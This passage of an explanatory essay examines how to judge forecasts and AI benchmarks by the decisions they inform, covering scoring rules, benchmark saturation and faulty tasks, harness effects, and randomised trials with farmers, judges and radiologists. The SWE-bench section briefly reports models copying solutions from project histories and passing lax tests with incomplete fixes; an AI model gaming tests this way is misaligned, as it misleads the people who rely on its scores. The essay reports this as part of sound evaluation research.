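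The researchers also reported the gap between the cost a user expected and the cost she incurred. They calculated it for each forecast separately, whereas Zhao and colleagues compare averages. Calculated this way, even a perfect 30% forecast of frost leaves a gap, because on any one night frost either occurs or doesn't. The actual costs are therefore the better guide to which model to use.

### Why general scores are still useful

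If scores can mislead particular users, a service might prefer to evaluate its forecasts only by the decisions they lead to. The economist Andrew Patton has argued that whoever asks for forecasts should specify the exact loss function in advance. Ehm and colleagues call this "a very valid point" and think anyone who pays forecasters by results should disclose the score. But they list many situations where nobody can supply a loss function. A national weather centre has hugely varied users, some companies keep their costs secret, and a researcher developing a new method may have no particular application in mind. A general score at least gives some weight to every threshold, including those of unknown users.

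General scores are also harder to tailor to a preferred result. A supporter of either weather model could truthfully advertise a frost task on which that model cost less. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) warns that people can introduce a score because it favours a particular system, and mentions the US tornado forecasts that John Finley published in 1884. Finley was right more than 96% of the time, but he would have been right 98% of the time had he never forecast a tornado. A strictly proper score gives forecasters no incentive to issue forecasts they don't believe, whoever the users are.

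The choice of score can change which forecast ranks higher. In one of Du's examples, the outcome follows a bell curve, and one forecaster makes the curve too wide while another makes it too narrow by the same factor. The log score ranks the wide forecast higher, CRPS ranks the narrow one higher, and the spherical score rates them equally.

Du recommends always including the log score, partly because it depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. He objects that CRPS can reward a forecast for having its median near the outcome even if it gave that outcome no chance. This is a serious fault for a bettor who is paid only on the exact result. It matters less to someone setting a heater, because a forecast one degree out harms her less than one ten degrees out.

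Evaluators should therefore choose the general score before seeing the results, and explain their choice. Also publishing the individual forecasts and outcomes takes little effort and lets users who know their thresholds calculate their own losses.

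## Checking whether a benchmark score bears on the decision

A user with a record of individual forecasts can work out what she would have lost by acting on them. A benchmark score usually gives her much less information, because it is an average over tasks that someone else chose and marked. She has to judge how it relates to the job she has in mind.

### The same-evidence-same-action test

In *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, Mansouri and Arai (2026) propose that a benchmark settles a decision only if the same action is right for all candidates with the same test evidence. A single pair with the same evidence but different right actions is enough to show that the evidence lacks information needed for the decision.

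Suppose a firm receives 1,000 invoices a month and pays a clerk $3 to check each one. The firm is considering letting an AI system pay them unchecked. Two systems both handle 96% of test invoices correctly, so the firm expects 40 errors a month from either. The first system's errors are all misread dates, which cost $15 each to fix. A quarter of the second system's errors send money to the wrong account, and each of those costs $1,000.

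Without checks, the first system's errors would cost 600 a month and the second's 10,450. Assuming the clerk, who costs 3,000, catches every error, the firm should stop checking the first system's work and keep checking the second's, although their scores are identical. The same would be true if both systems scored 98% and each kept its current mix of errors, because the costs would then be 300 and 5,225.

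If the clerk cost only 0.5 per invoice, or 500 a month, a score of 96% would be enough to decide. The firm should have the clerk check any system with that score, because its 40 errors would cost 600 even if all of them were the cheap kind.

Let E(s) be the test evidence about candidate s, and let D(s) be the action that s calls for. The benchmark determines the decision exactly when there is a rule φ such that D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every candidate. If such a rule exists, candidates with the same evidence call for the same action. Conversely, if candidates with the same evidence always call for the same action, φ can assign that action to that evidence.

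When E isn't enough to determine the action, nothing calculated from E alone, such as an error bar or a ranking, will be enough either. To tell the two invoice systems apart, the firm needs a fact that can't be calculated from the 96%, such as the number of wrong payments. The benchmark's owner may already have that number and only need to publish it.

Additional benchmark scores help only if they provide new information. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) notes that the developers of the language model Kimi K2.5 reported 43 rows of benchmark results. It presents a method for predicting a model's remaining scores from whichever ones are already known, and the errors shrink quickly as more scores are added. If the firm could have predicted the forty-third score from the first few, seeing it should not change the firm's decision.

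A benchmark can fail Mansouri and Arai's test and still be useful. The gardener's signal C would fail because not every night with a 30% forecast brings frost, but it still saves her 0.1 a night. A benchmark passes only if no further information could improve the decision. If it fails, the value-of-information calculation shows whether the missing information is worth getting.

### Paying for the missing measurement

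Mansouri and Arai replayed such decisions on datasets where they already had the right answers. One was JARVIS, a public collection of materials data. The benchmark scored models on how well they predicted a material's formation energy, which is related to its stability. But the decision depended on the band gap, which affects how the material conducts electricity. A material qualified if its band gap was above one electronvolt.

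For each material, the first policy chose the action that was right for most materials with similar predicted formation energies. Across 15 published models, it made the wrong decision for 20.3% of materials. The second policy decided immediately only if the same action was right for all the similar materials. Otherwise, it sent the material for a band-gap measurement, and wrong decisions fell to 0.128%.

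Most of that improvement came from measuring nearly every material. The second policy decided only 2.46% of the materials without measuring them, and the replay treated every measurement as correct. For every 1,000 materials, a laboratory would make about 975 measurements to avoid about 202 false decisions. The policy therefore saves money only if a measurement costs less than 20.7% of what a false decision costs.

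The second replay used Tox21, a dataset of toxicity tests, and tried to predict the result of one test from seven others. The seven results almost never determined the eighth, since 97.9% of the evidence was mixed. Yet following the majority was wrong for only 1.19% of compounds, because nearly all compounds gave the same result on the eighth test. Running that test on unresolved compounds cut the errors to 0.027%, but this was worthwhile only if the test cost less than 1.18% of the cost of a false decision. If a measurement costs 5% as much as a false decision, it is worth buying for the JARVIS materials but not for the Tox21 compounds, even though the benchmark evidence leaves almost every case unresolved in both datasets.

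When a laboratory takes a measurement, it should choose one that bears on the decision. In a further replay with 187 materials, a second kind of band-gap calculation settled 72.0% of cases, while a measurement resembling formation energy settled 15.1%. The comparison favored the band-gap calculation because it had a correlation of 0.98 with the quantity that determined the decision, and the other measurement was formation energy with artificial noise added.

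These percentages come from chemistry and materials data, so they don't carry over to language models. The same reasoning does, but it is harder to apply. Mansouri and Arai could group large numbers of materials by score and look up the right decision for each. A firm choosing a language model may have only a handful of serious candidates, and it won't know the right decision about any of them until it has used them for a while. It will usually have to ask instead whether a pair like the two invoice systems is plausible.

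A firm can again count cases when it looks at individual outputs. With a log of 10,000 processed invoices, it could group them by what it knew when it processed each one, such as the system's stated confidence and the size of the bill. The groups with no expensive errors would be the first it stopped checking.

### When the average hides the relevant cases

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well language models handle conversations about health. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 marking criteria that clinicians developed (Liu and Liu, 2025, *Dissecting HealthBench*). Suppose a crisis helpline wants to know whether a model would respond safely to its callers. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an analysis in the journal *BMJ Mental Health*, identified 332 of the conversations as being about mental health. Of those, about 15 (4.5%) involved a suicidal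 crisis, about three (0.9%) involved psychosis, and about 89 (26.8%) involved postpartum depression.

If a model went from full marks to zero on all 15 suicidal-crisis conversations, its average score over the 5,000 conversations would fall by only 0.3 percentage points. The helpline could easily overlook a change of that size or attribute it to chance.

A separate score for mental health would help only a little. In the same analysis, models' mental health scores differed from their overall scores by between −0.034 and +0.047, on a scale where 1 is full marks. These differences are modest, and with a few hundred conversations, some may be due to chance. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) now gives developers a mental health subset of HealthBench that clinicians have reviewed. But a subset can't contain more conversations about suicidal crises or psychosis than HealthBench does, so the helpline needs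 new test conversations.

Marking answers as simply right or wrong also hides relevant differences, as with the two invoice systems. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) argues that the size of errors is critical once a system is in use. It suggests that models may do well on benchmarks and then disappoint the companies that deploy them partly because benchmarks ignore catastrophic errors, test answers leak, and the quality of a model's responses varies. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it is easy to check whether a particular benchmark ignores catastrophic errors by reading how it marks answers.

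### When the choice is between close alternatives

Some developers have a model write several answers to the same question and a second model, the judge, pick the best one. They often check the judge by calculating how well its scores correlate with trusted scores across many questions. Landesberg (2026) shows in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* that this check can be misleading.

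The judge, GPT-5, scored four answers to each of 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would find acceptable. But choosing the answer it scored highest brought only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have brought. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

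Much of the correlation came from differences between questions. If a judge gave 80 to all four answers to an easy question and 40 to all four answers to a hard one, its scores would correlate well with quality but would be no use for choosing between answers to the same question. In Landesberg's data, differences between questions made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The correlation among answers to the same question was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so it gave two answers to the same question the same score in 67% of comparisons.

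Asking the judge directly which of two answers was better raised the captured share of the possible improvement from 21.1% to 61.2%. The test pairs included some deliberately easy ones, which inflated the figure, and Landesberg found that the gains did not always carry over to choices among four answers. Among pairs that the judge had previously scored as ties, the judge picked the better answer 94.1% of the time when the two differed greatly in quality and 66.3% of the time when they were close. These results depend on the accuracy of the reference scores, which came with the dataset and which Landesberg took as given.

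Someone buying an AI system can run into the same problem. A benchmark might rank a hundred models roughly correctly because most of them differ widely in performance, but be little help in choosing between the two similar models on her shortlist. She should look for evidence of how well it distinguishes models that close in performance.

### When the difference is too small to measure

A benchmark has a limited number of tasks, so luck accounts for part of any difference in scores. If a system solves a share s of n tasks, the standard error of its score is √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, that is 1.8 percentage points. If two systems score near 80% on this benchmark and their results are independent, the gap between their scores has to be about five points before luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

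Comparing the systems task by task is usually more precise. As with the two frost models, only the cases where they differ help show which is better. Suppose a new system scores 82% on the 500 tasks and the old one scores 80%. They get different results on 40 tasks, of which the new system solves 25 and the old one solves 15. If the systems were equally good, the new one would solve at least 25 of those 40 about one time in 13. That is weak evidence for paying more for the new system, but it is enough to justify switching if switching is free.

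As leading systems approach a benchmark's maximum score, the gaps between them often become too small to measure. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text-only benchmarks. For each one, it divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error. It rated 29 of the 60 as having high or very high saturation.

The count of 29 depends heavily on an unusual choice in the calculation. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of tasks in the formula for the standard error, so that very large tests would not dominate the results. A benchmark with 500 tasks therefore counts as having about 22. Suppose its best model scores 83% and its fifth-best 76%. By the ordinary formula, this gap is nearly three standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but their index puts the benchmark in the "high saturation" group.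 When they used the actual number of tasks, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same group out of five. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, so it is more trustworthy than the count.

The study found no sign that keeping test questions private prevents saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how saturation was calculated.

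Saturation matters when choosing among the best systems, but it may not matter when checking whether a cheap model has caught up with them, because the cheap model could still be 20 points behind. If the tasks represent the job well, scores bunched near 100% may simply mean that the leading systems can do the job. Small gaps near the top can still be valuable. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, which would matter to the invoice firm, but on a 500-task benchmark the difference is only five tasks.

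### When tasks are faulty or answers have leaked

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. In six months the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wondered whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. One problem's tests failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned.

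The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for that model, but that is still about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those are practically impossible, a model that fixes every bug properly and has never seen the answers would score about 84%, so a rise from 81% to 86% would be a reason for suspicion. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. Every leading model OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks, so all of them had seen part of the benchmark in training.

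OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later also audited SWE-bench Pro, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

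The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the 30% of tasks that are broken were impossible to pass, no model could have scored more than 70%, so models must be passing some of them. Some of those tasks have tests so lax that incomplete fixes pass. On others, a model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. It's hard to say how much of the 57-point rise reflects better programming.

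Different faults in a benchmark affect decisions differently. Tests that reject correct solutions make models look less capable than they are, which is dangerous if a developer is using the score to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Leaked answers make models look more capable than they are, which is the greater concern for a buyer. A fault that lowers every model's score equally doesn't affect their ranking. Leaks are less likely to affect all models equally, because developers train their models on different data.

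### When the score depends on the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time of the test, played them through two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The scores and rounded costs below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

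| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness, and at a lower cost. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed its history.

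Readers can easily mistake the effect of a new harness for the effect of a new model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the new model was much better, but the comparison exaggerated the gain.

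Which of Astra's two results matters more depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same conditions. A firm that will use Astra with OpenAI's own memory features should give more weight to the Provider Adapter results. A firm whose own software discards the model's reasoning after every step should expect results closer to the Standard ones. It might gain more from fixing that software than from buying a better model, and it can test this on a few of its own tasks.

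### Benchmarks checked against outcomes

The best reason to rely on a benchmark is evidence that its scores predict what happens in use. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) provides a rare example. In this benchmark, language models manage the call centres of simulated banks. Every model considers the same changes, such as cutting two staff or introducing an AI voice agent, and forecasts a range for each effect.

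Siddiqui and Perera then asked 12 models to forecast the effects of 33 changes that real organisations had made. Sixteen involved software teams adopting AI tools, 11 involved call centres, and the other six were workplace trials. They disguised the cases and excluded a model from any case if it seemed to have prior information about the outcome.

The models' ranking on the benchmark closely matched their ranking on the real changes, with a rank correlation of 0.92. In 89% of pairs, the model with the higher benchmark score was also better at forecasting the real changes. The more expensive model was the better forecaster in 67% of pairs, and the model ranked higher on LMArena, which is based on users' preferences, was better in 60%.

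This is good evidence by the standards of the field, but not strong enough to treat the correlation of 0.92 as settled. The 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.92, and it leaves out the uncertainty in the benchmark scores. Without the two changes at one US bank, the correlation falls to 0.73. The evidence that the models differed on the real changes was also modest (p = 0.07). Both rankings reward models for giving ranges of a suitable width, so part of the agreement may reflect that skill rather than better estimates of the effects. Siddiqui works for Afterflow, the company that publishes the benchmark. The simulator and the real cases are private, which protects future tests but prevents outsiders from repeating the study.

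RehearsalBench also gives a real example of two models that forecast about equally well but differ as planners. Claude Haiku 5.5 cut the error of a "no effect" forecast by 62%, and GPT-6 Luna cut it by 59%. When they chose plans for the simulated banks, Haiku's plans saved at least 5% of total costs on average, while Luna's saved 0.7%. The forecast score could help a manager choose a forecaster, but it would be a poor guide for choosing a planner. Siddiqui and Perera did not test any of the plans in a real call centre.

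Even when a ranking is correct, the top-ranked model can also give a manager a bad forecast. All nine models in the main ranking predicted that a voice agent would cause about five times as many extra repeat calls as it did in the simulator. If her decision depended on that number, choosing the top-ranked model wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) compared 23 models on four well-known tests of common sense and on eight other tasks that require it. Test scores consistently predicted results on only a few of the tasks. Revised versions of the tests ranked the models in much the same order and predicted no better. A benchmark's name is therefore weak evidence that its scores will predict performance on a task, even when the task seems to require the named ability.

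### A short check before acting on a score

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) compares benchmarks with psychological tests and argues that any conclusion from a score depends on conditions that the person using the score should state and check. For a practical decision, this takes three steps, which the invoice firm could apply to a new system that scores 96% as follows.

1. Name the action. The firm is deciding whether to stop paying the clerk 3,000 a month to check invoices.
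2. Name the evidence that would reverse it. If all 40 expected errors are misread dates, they cost 600 a month and the firm should stop the checks. Each error that sends money to the wrong account adds 985. Two of those would bring the total to 2,570 and three would bring it to 3,555, so three wrong payments per 1,000 invoices would be enough to keep the clerk.
3. See whether the benchmark contains that evidence. It would have to record which account each payment went to, use invoices like the firm's, and run the system with similar software. It would also have to be large enough. A system that misdirects six payments in 1,000 would still get through a 500-invoice test without a single wrong payment about one time in 20. To be similarly confident that the rate is below three in 1,000, the firm would need about 1,000 invoices with no wrong payments.

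If the benchmark lacks the evidence, the firm should compare the cost of getting it with the possible saving, which is at most 2,400 a month. Here the firm can get it almost for free by installing the system, keeping the clerk on for another month, and asking her to count the payments that would have gone to the wrong account.

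## Checking whether people and institutions act on better forecasts

The gardener reads every forecast, understands it, and does whatever costs her least on average. Real users may ignore a forecast, misread it, or lack the money to act on it. Researchers can test whether a forecast changes decisions by giving it to randomly chosen people and comparing their decisions with those of people who didn't receive it.

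### Farmers who learned when the monsoon would arrive

*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind in Telangana, in southern India. Farmers there have to commit land and money before they know when the monsoon rains will begin. In past years when the rains came three weeks late, cotton farmers lost 6.9% to 11.5% of their usual yield and rice farmers lost 2.7% to 4.5%.

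The researchers picked five farmers in each of 250 villages. They randomly offered some villages a forecast of when the rains would start, some an insurance policy against a late monsoon, and the rest nothing. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Research about 40 days before the rains. It would have been right to within a week in 37 of the previous 50 years.

To measure when farmers expected the rains to start, interviewers asked each one to spread ten beans over a calendar of roughly two-week periods. Farmers' average guesses missed the actual start by about ten days without the forecast and about seven with it. Farmers therefore moved towards the forecast without adopting it completely, as one would expect if they also gave weight to what they already believed.

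In 2022 the forecast was for an average monsoon, and the rain came on time. The forecast was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected it late. Burlig and colleagues split the farmers into thirds by when they had originally expected the rain, and compared each third with similar farmers who got no forecast.

| Effect of the forecast | Expected early rain | Expected average rain | Expected late rain |
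|---|---|---|---|
| Land planted | −22% | −3% | +21% |
| Spending on seed, labour and other inputs | −9% | −4% | +31% |
| Share growing a cash crop (percentage points) | +1.5 | +4.5 | +17 |
| Farm profit | −$401 | −$119 | −$65 |

The optimists planted less, and the pessimists spent more and grew more cash crops. Each of these three changes is unlikely to be due to chance, but the optimists' small cut in spending could be. Averaged over all farmers, the effects on planting and spending roughly cancel out, so an evaluator who had not asked about beliefs beforehand could have concluded that the forecast did nothing.

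The effect on profits is much less clear. Floods hit many of the villages in July. Among farmers who escaped them, the pessimists' profits rose by an estimated $498, but the standard error was $518. The optimists' loss of $401 is unexpected, because the forecast was supposed to help them too. Their lower spending on inputs doesn't explain the loss, since profit is already net of that spending. Some seem to have turned to other business, but the estimated gain there was only $80.

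The best evidence that farmers benefited is that food consumption per person rose by 7% and an index of living standards rose by 0.06 standard deviations. Both results only just pass the usual test for statistical significance, so the evidence that farmers acted on the forecast is stronger than the evidence that they gained from it. The experiment also covered only one season, and the forecast was right that season. In about a quarter of years the forecast would miss by more than a week, and this experiment can't show what farmers would lose by trusting it in those years.

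### Why changed decisions can be better evidence than profits

In 2025, an Indian government programme sent weekly monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The forecasting system combines two AI weather models with rainfall records, as Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. They argue that evaluators should count how many farmers change a decision because, under certain assumptions, at least that many benefit.

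The argument needs four assumptions:

- The forecasts are calibrated.
- They take in all the weather information that farmers believe they take in.
- Farmers understand them.
- Each farmer has a single best decision before seeing the forecast and a single best decision after it.

If a farmer changes her decision after seeing a forecast, her new choice must be better on average, given that forecast, than her old one, and if she doesn't change it, she loses nothing. So anyone who would change a decision after at least one possible forecast benefits from the service on average. This is the converse of the zero condition for the value of information, which says that information has no value if it could never change a decision.

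The count is a lower bound because nobody changes their plans every year. Suppose 400 of 1,000 farmers would switch crops if the forecast were for late rain, which happens one year in four. On average 100 farmers a year switch, but all 400 benefit from having the service. (The published proof compares the payoffs farmers actually get where it needs the payoffs they expect, but the result holds once that is corrected.)

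Profits can mislead even when an evaluator measures them perfectly. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a farmer who earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought. With insurance, she earns 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. Droughts come one year in ten, and at those odds she prefers to go without insurance, for an average income of 90. A forecaster then starts telling her in 80% of years that there will be no drought, and in the other 20% that the chance of drought is 50%. She now buys insurance in the risky years. Her average income falls to 89.7, but she is insured in every drought, so she never has a year with no income. If she values income by its square root, she is better off, although an evaluator who compared only average incomes would conclude that the forecast had harmed her.

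A single season gives only one sample of the weather. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of a regional flood and no flood comes, every farmer who took precautions will have wasted money. The evaluator would need data from many seasons or many regions, because even a million farmers surveyed in one region after one season would all have had the same weather.

Decisions are also easier to measure precisely than profits, which depend on pests, prices and floods as well. Aitken and colleagues prove that for any test based on payoffs, some test based on decisions does at least as well, provided the evaluator can observe every decision that the forecast affects. In the Telangana study, the pessimists' spending rose by $442, with a standard error of $185, while the standard error for their profits was $344. If profits had also risen by $442, the rise would have been indistinguishable from luck. Measuring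 profits as precisely as spending would have required about three and a half times as many farmers.

But the assumptions matter, because a farmer who trusts an overconfident forecast also changes her decisions, and she may be worse off. An evaluator can check calibration against past weather, but has to ask farmers whether they understood the message. An experiment also can't identify which people changed their minds. It only compares groups, so people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. The 17-point rise in cash crops therefore means the forecast led at least about 17% of the pessimists to switch.

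Aitken and colleagues set a strict test by comparing forecasts with what farmers already know, including whether the monsoon has begun. In one part of India, the historical record alone gives a 9% chance that the monsoon will begin in the week after 26 June, but the chance is 42% among years when it had not begun by that date. One week ahead, the new system's Brier score was about 25% better than the plain historical record's but about 15% better than that of an observant farmer's expectations, so part of the larger improvement reflected what farmers already knew.

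The programme reached 38 million farmers, but that figure doesn't show how many acted on the forecasts. Aitken and colleagues check the accuracy of the 2025 forecasts but rely on earlier research, mainly the Telangana experiment, for evidence that farmers respond to them. In seven of the programme's 28 areas, the rains had begun, by the definition that matters for crops, before any forecast went out.

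### Judges who saw a risk score

Judges decide about risk every day, while the farmers in Telangana had little training in using forecasts. In many American courts, judges now see an algorithm's estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime before trial. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) calculates these estimates from age and eight facts about criminal history. Each jurisdiction sets its own rules for turning the estimates into a recommendation about release and bail.

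*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first randomised trial of pretrial risk scores in real courtrooms. In Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and its recommendation in randomly selected cases. The preliminary data showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour.

A larger trial in Utah had a different result. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on 9,855 first arrests in four counties. The judges worked from paper files, without a hearing, and saw the PSA for a random half or so of the defendants. The table shows each combination of decision and recommendation as a share of all cases in its group. (The bottom row is what remains after the figures that Imai and colleagues give.)

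| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Release, as recommended | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release, against the recommendation | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Cash bail, although the PSA recommended release | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Cash bail, and the PSA did not recommend release | 29.0% | 30.3% |

Judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) released 23.6% of defendants without cash bail, compared with 18.3% for judges who didn't. With nearly 5,000 cases in each group, chance alone would almost never produce so large a gap. Nearly all the difference came from cases where the PSA recommended release. Even in those cases, judges who saw the recommendation still demanded bail about 72% of the time.

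As in Telangana, the effect on outcomes is harder to detect. The published rates imply that about 16% of defendants were arrested again within two years when the judge did not see the PSA, and about 17% when the judge did. The difference is 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about the same size.

#### Whether the judges' decisions improved

Nobody can observe what a defendant who got bail would have done if the judge had released him outright. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) addresses this problem by randomly assigning whether the judge sees an algorithm's score for each defendant. The two groups of defendants should then contain about the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released. If judges who see the score release more of these people, they must be imposing unnecessary bail on fewer. In the Wisconsin data, the algorithm's recommendations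 did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the algorithm would have done worse than the judge on its own.

The same reasoning applies to the Utah counts. Per 1,000 cases, seeing the PSA led judges to release about 53 more people. Roughly 45 of them were not arrested again within two years, and eight were. The risk of rearrest among the extra releases was therefore about 16%, which is acceptable to a judge who favors release at any risk below 20% but too high for one whose threshold is 10%. The estimate of eight has a wide margin of error and could plausibly be as low as two or as high as 15.

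This calculation uses only what happens after release. Imai and colleagues object that a risk score has the same limitation. The score predicts what a defendant will do if released, but a judge also needs to know what bail would change. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of a new arrest if released, and bail would lower the first one's risk to 10% but leave the second one's unchanged. Both have the same score, and a more accurate score would not help the judge tell which defendant bail would affect.

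Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups: those who would stay out of trouble either way, those who would offend only if released, those who would offend only if bail was set (because, say, jail cost them a job), and those who would offend regardless. A risk score combines the second and fourth groups, who would both offend if released. Imai and colleagues instead propose "triage scores", which attach a separate value to each decision for each group. To estimate those values, they compare defendants with similar files who got different decisions. This works only if nothing outside the file influenced both the decision and the defendant's later behaviour. That assumption is unusually plausible in Utah, because the researchers had the same papers as the judges, but they can't prove it.

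### Radiologists who saw an AI's reading

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from past patients' chest X-rays. The experiment varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. Seeing the history improved their diagnoses, but seeing the AI's predictions did not improve them on average, although the predictions contained useful information.

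Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those of an ideal reader who combined the same information correctly. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight relative to their own and treated the two opinions as independent, although both came largely from the same image.

The second mistake can be serious. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist and an AI each put the chance at 30% for a particular patient. If their estimates are based on independent evidence, the combined estimate should be about 62%. If both are based on the same shadow on the scan, it should still be 30%. A doctor who treats patients when the chance is at least 50% would treat this one only if she counted the shadow twice.

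Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital would usually do better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist who sees the AI's reading. This depends on the mistakes persisting, and training or a better display might reduce them. Results from experiments like this one also may not hold for later systems, since reviewers may become less careful as AI improves.

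### Measuring the information that people leave unused

If a better forecast doesn't improve decisions, either it gave people no new information or they failed to use it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, offer a way to distinguish these explanations. They treat a person's past decisions as a signal and measure how much better an ideal user could do with those decisions plus the forecast than with the decisions alone. If there is no improvement, the person's decisions already reflect everything useful in the forecast.

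Suppose the gardener has had signal C, with its forecasts of 30% and 7.8%, for 1,000 nights. She also looks at the sky and often acts on what she sees there instead of the forecast.

| What she did | Forecast | Nights | Frosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 30% | 20 | 6 |
| Covered | 7.8% | 80 | 28 |
| Left bare | 30% | 80 | 24 |
| Left bare | 7.8% | 820 | 42 |

Covering the seedlings cost her 2 on each of 100 nights, and 66 frosts on bare seedlings cost her 10 each, for a total of 860. Simply obeying the forecast would have cost her 900, so she could fairly say that her own judgment was better. But frost came on 30% of the nights in the third row, which is above her 20% threshold. If she had also covered the seedlings on those nights, her total would have been 780, or 80 less.

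Guo and colleagues also use the method to choose between AI models. The most accurate model may mostly provide information a person already has, so a less accurate model that provides different information could improve her decisions more.

The Utah judges may also be leaving some of the information in the PSA's recommendations unused. Among the defendants they released after seeing the PSA, 11.8% of those it had recommended releasing were arrested again, compared with 15.9% of the others, although chance could explain a gap of this size. This information would help only a judge whose threshold for detention lies between the two rates. A judge who detains only defendants with more than a 20% risk of a new arrest would release both groups anyway.

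The method has two weaknesses. An ideal user chosen with hindsight will find patterns that are only luck when there are many categories and few cases, so the evaluator should test any proposed rule on new cases. The evaluator also has to assume the payoffs. If the gardener left her seedlings bare on some nights because she had a bad back, the burden of covering them would have been more than 2, and she may have wasted nothing.

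### The dispute over paying for forecasts

The farmers, judges and radiologists all had a specific decision to make. Much of philanthropists' spending on forecasting has gone to tournaments, websites and research on world events and AI, where it is less clear who would act differently because of a forecast. In 2026, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to give where it does the most good, argued that donors in that movement should stop funding forecasting.

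The essay puts their spending at close to $100 million. Its author sees no case in which forecasting demonstrably improved an important decision, and contrasts this with campaigns that got hens out of cages or distributed malaria nets. The author argues that forecasting survives because people in the movement enjoy it. The author was once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold and has made money on another site, so would gain status if forecasting proved useful. Arguing against one's own interest makes a claim more credible, but it isn't evidence about how officials use forecasts.

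The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of the institute's influence is confidential. He says it has informed AI companies' safety policies, including their handling of biological risk, and has advised senior US national security officials. According to the essay, the institute has received tens of millions of dollars, so he has an obvious interest in the answer, and he discloses that interest. He also concedes that forecasting has fallen well short of his hopes. For instance, experts and proven forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks.

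His best public example is a grant programme. Forecasters in one of the institute's tournaments predicted that most existing AI benchmarks would soon saturate. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. The funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, later invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament in its announcement. The chief executive says the institute was told that the tournament had partly inspired the programme.

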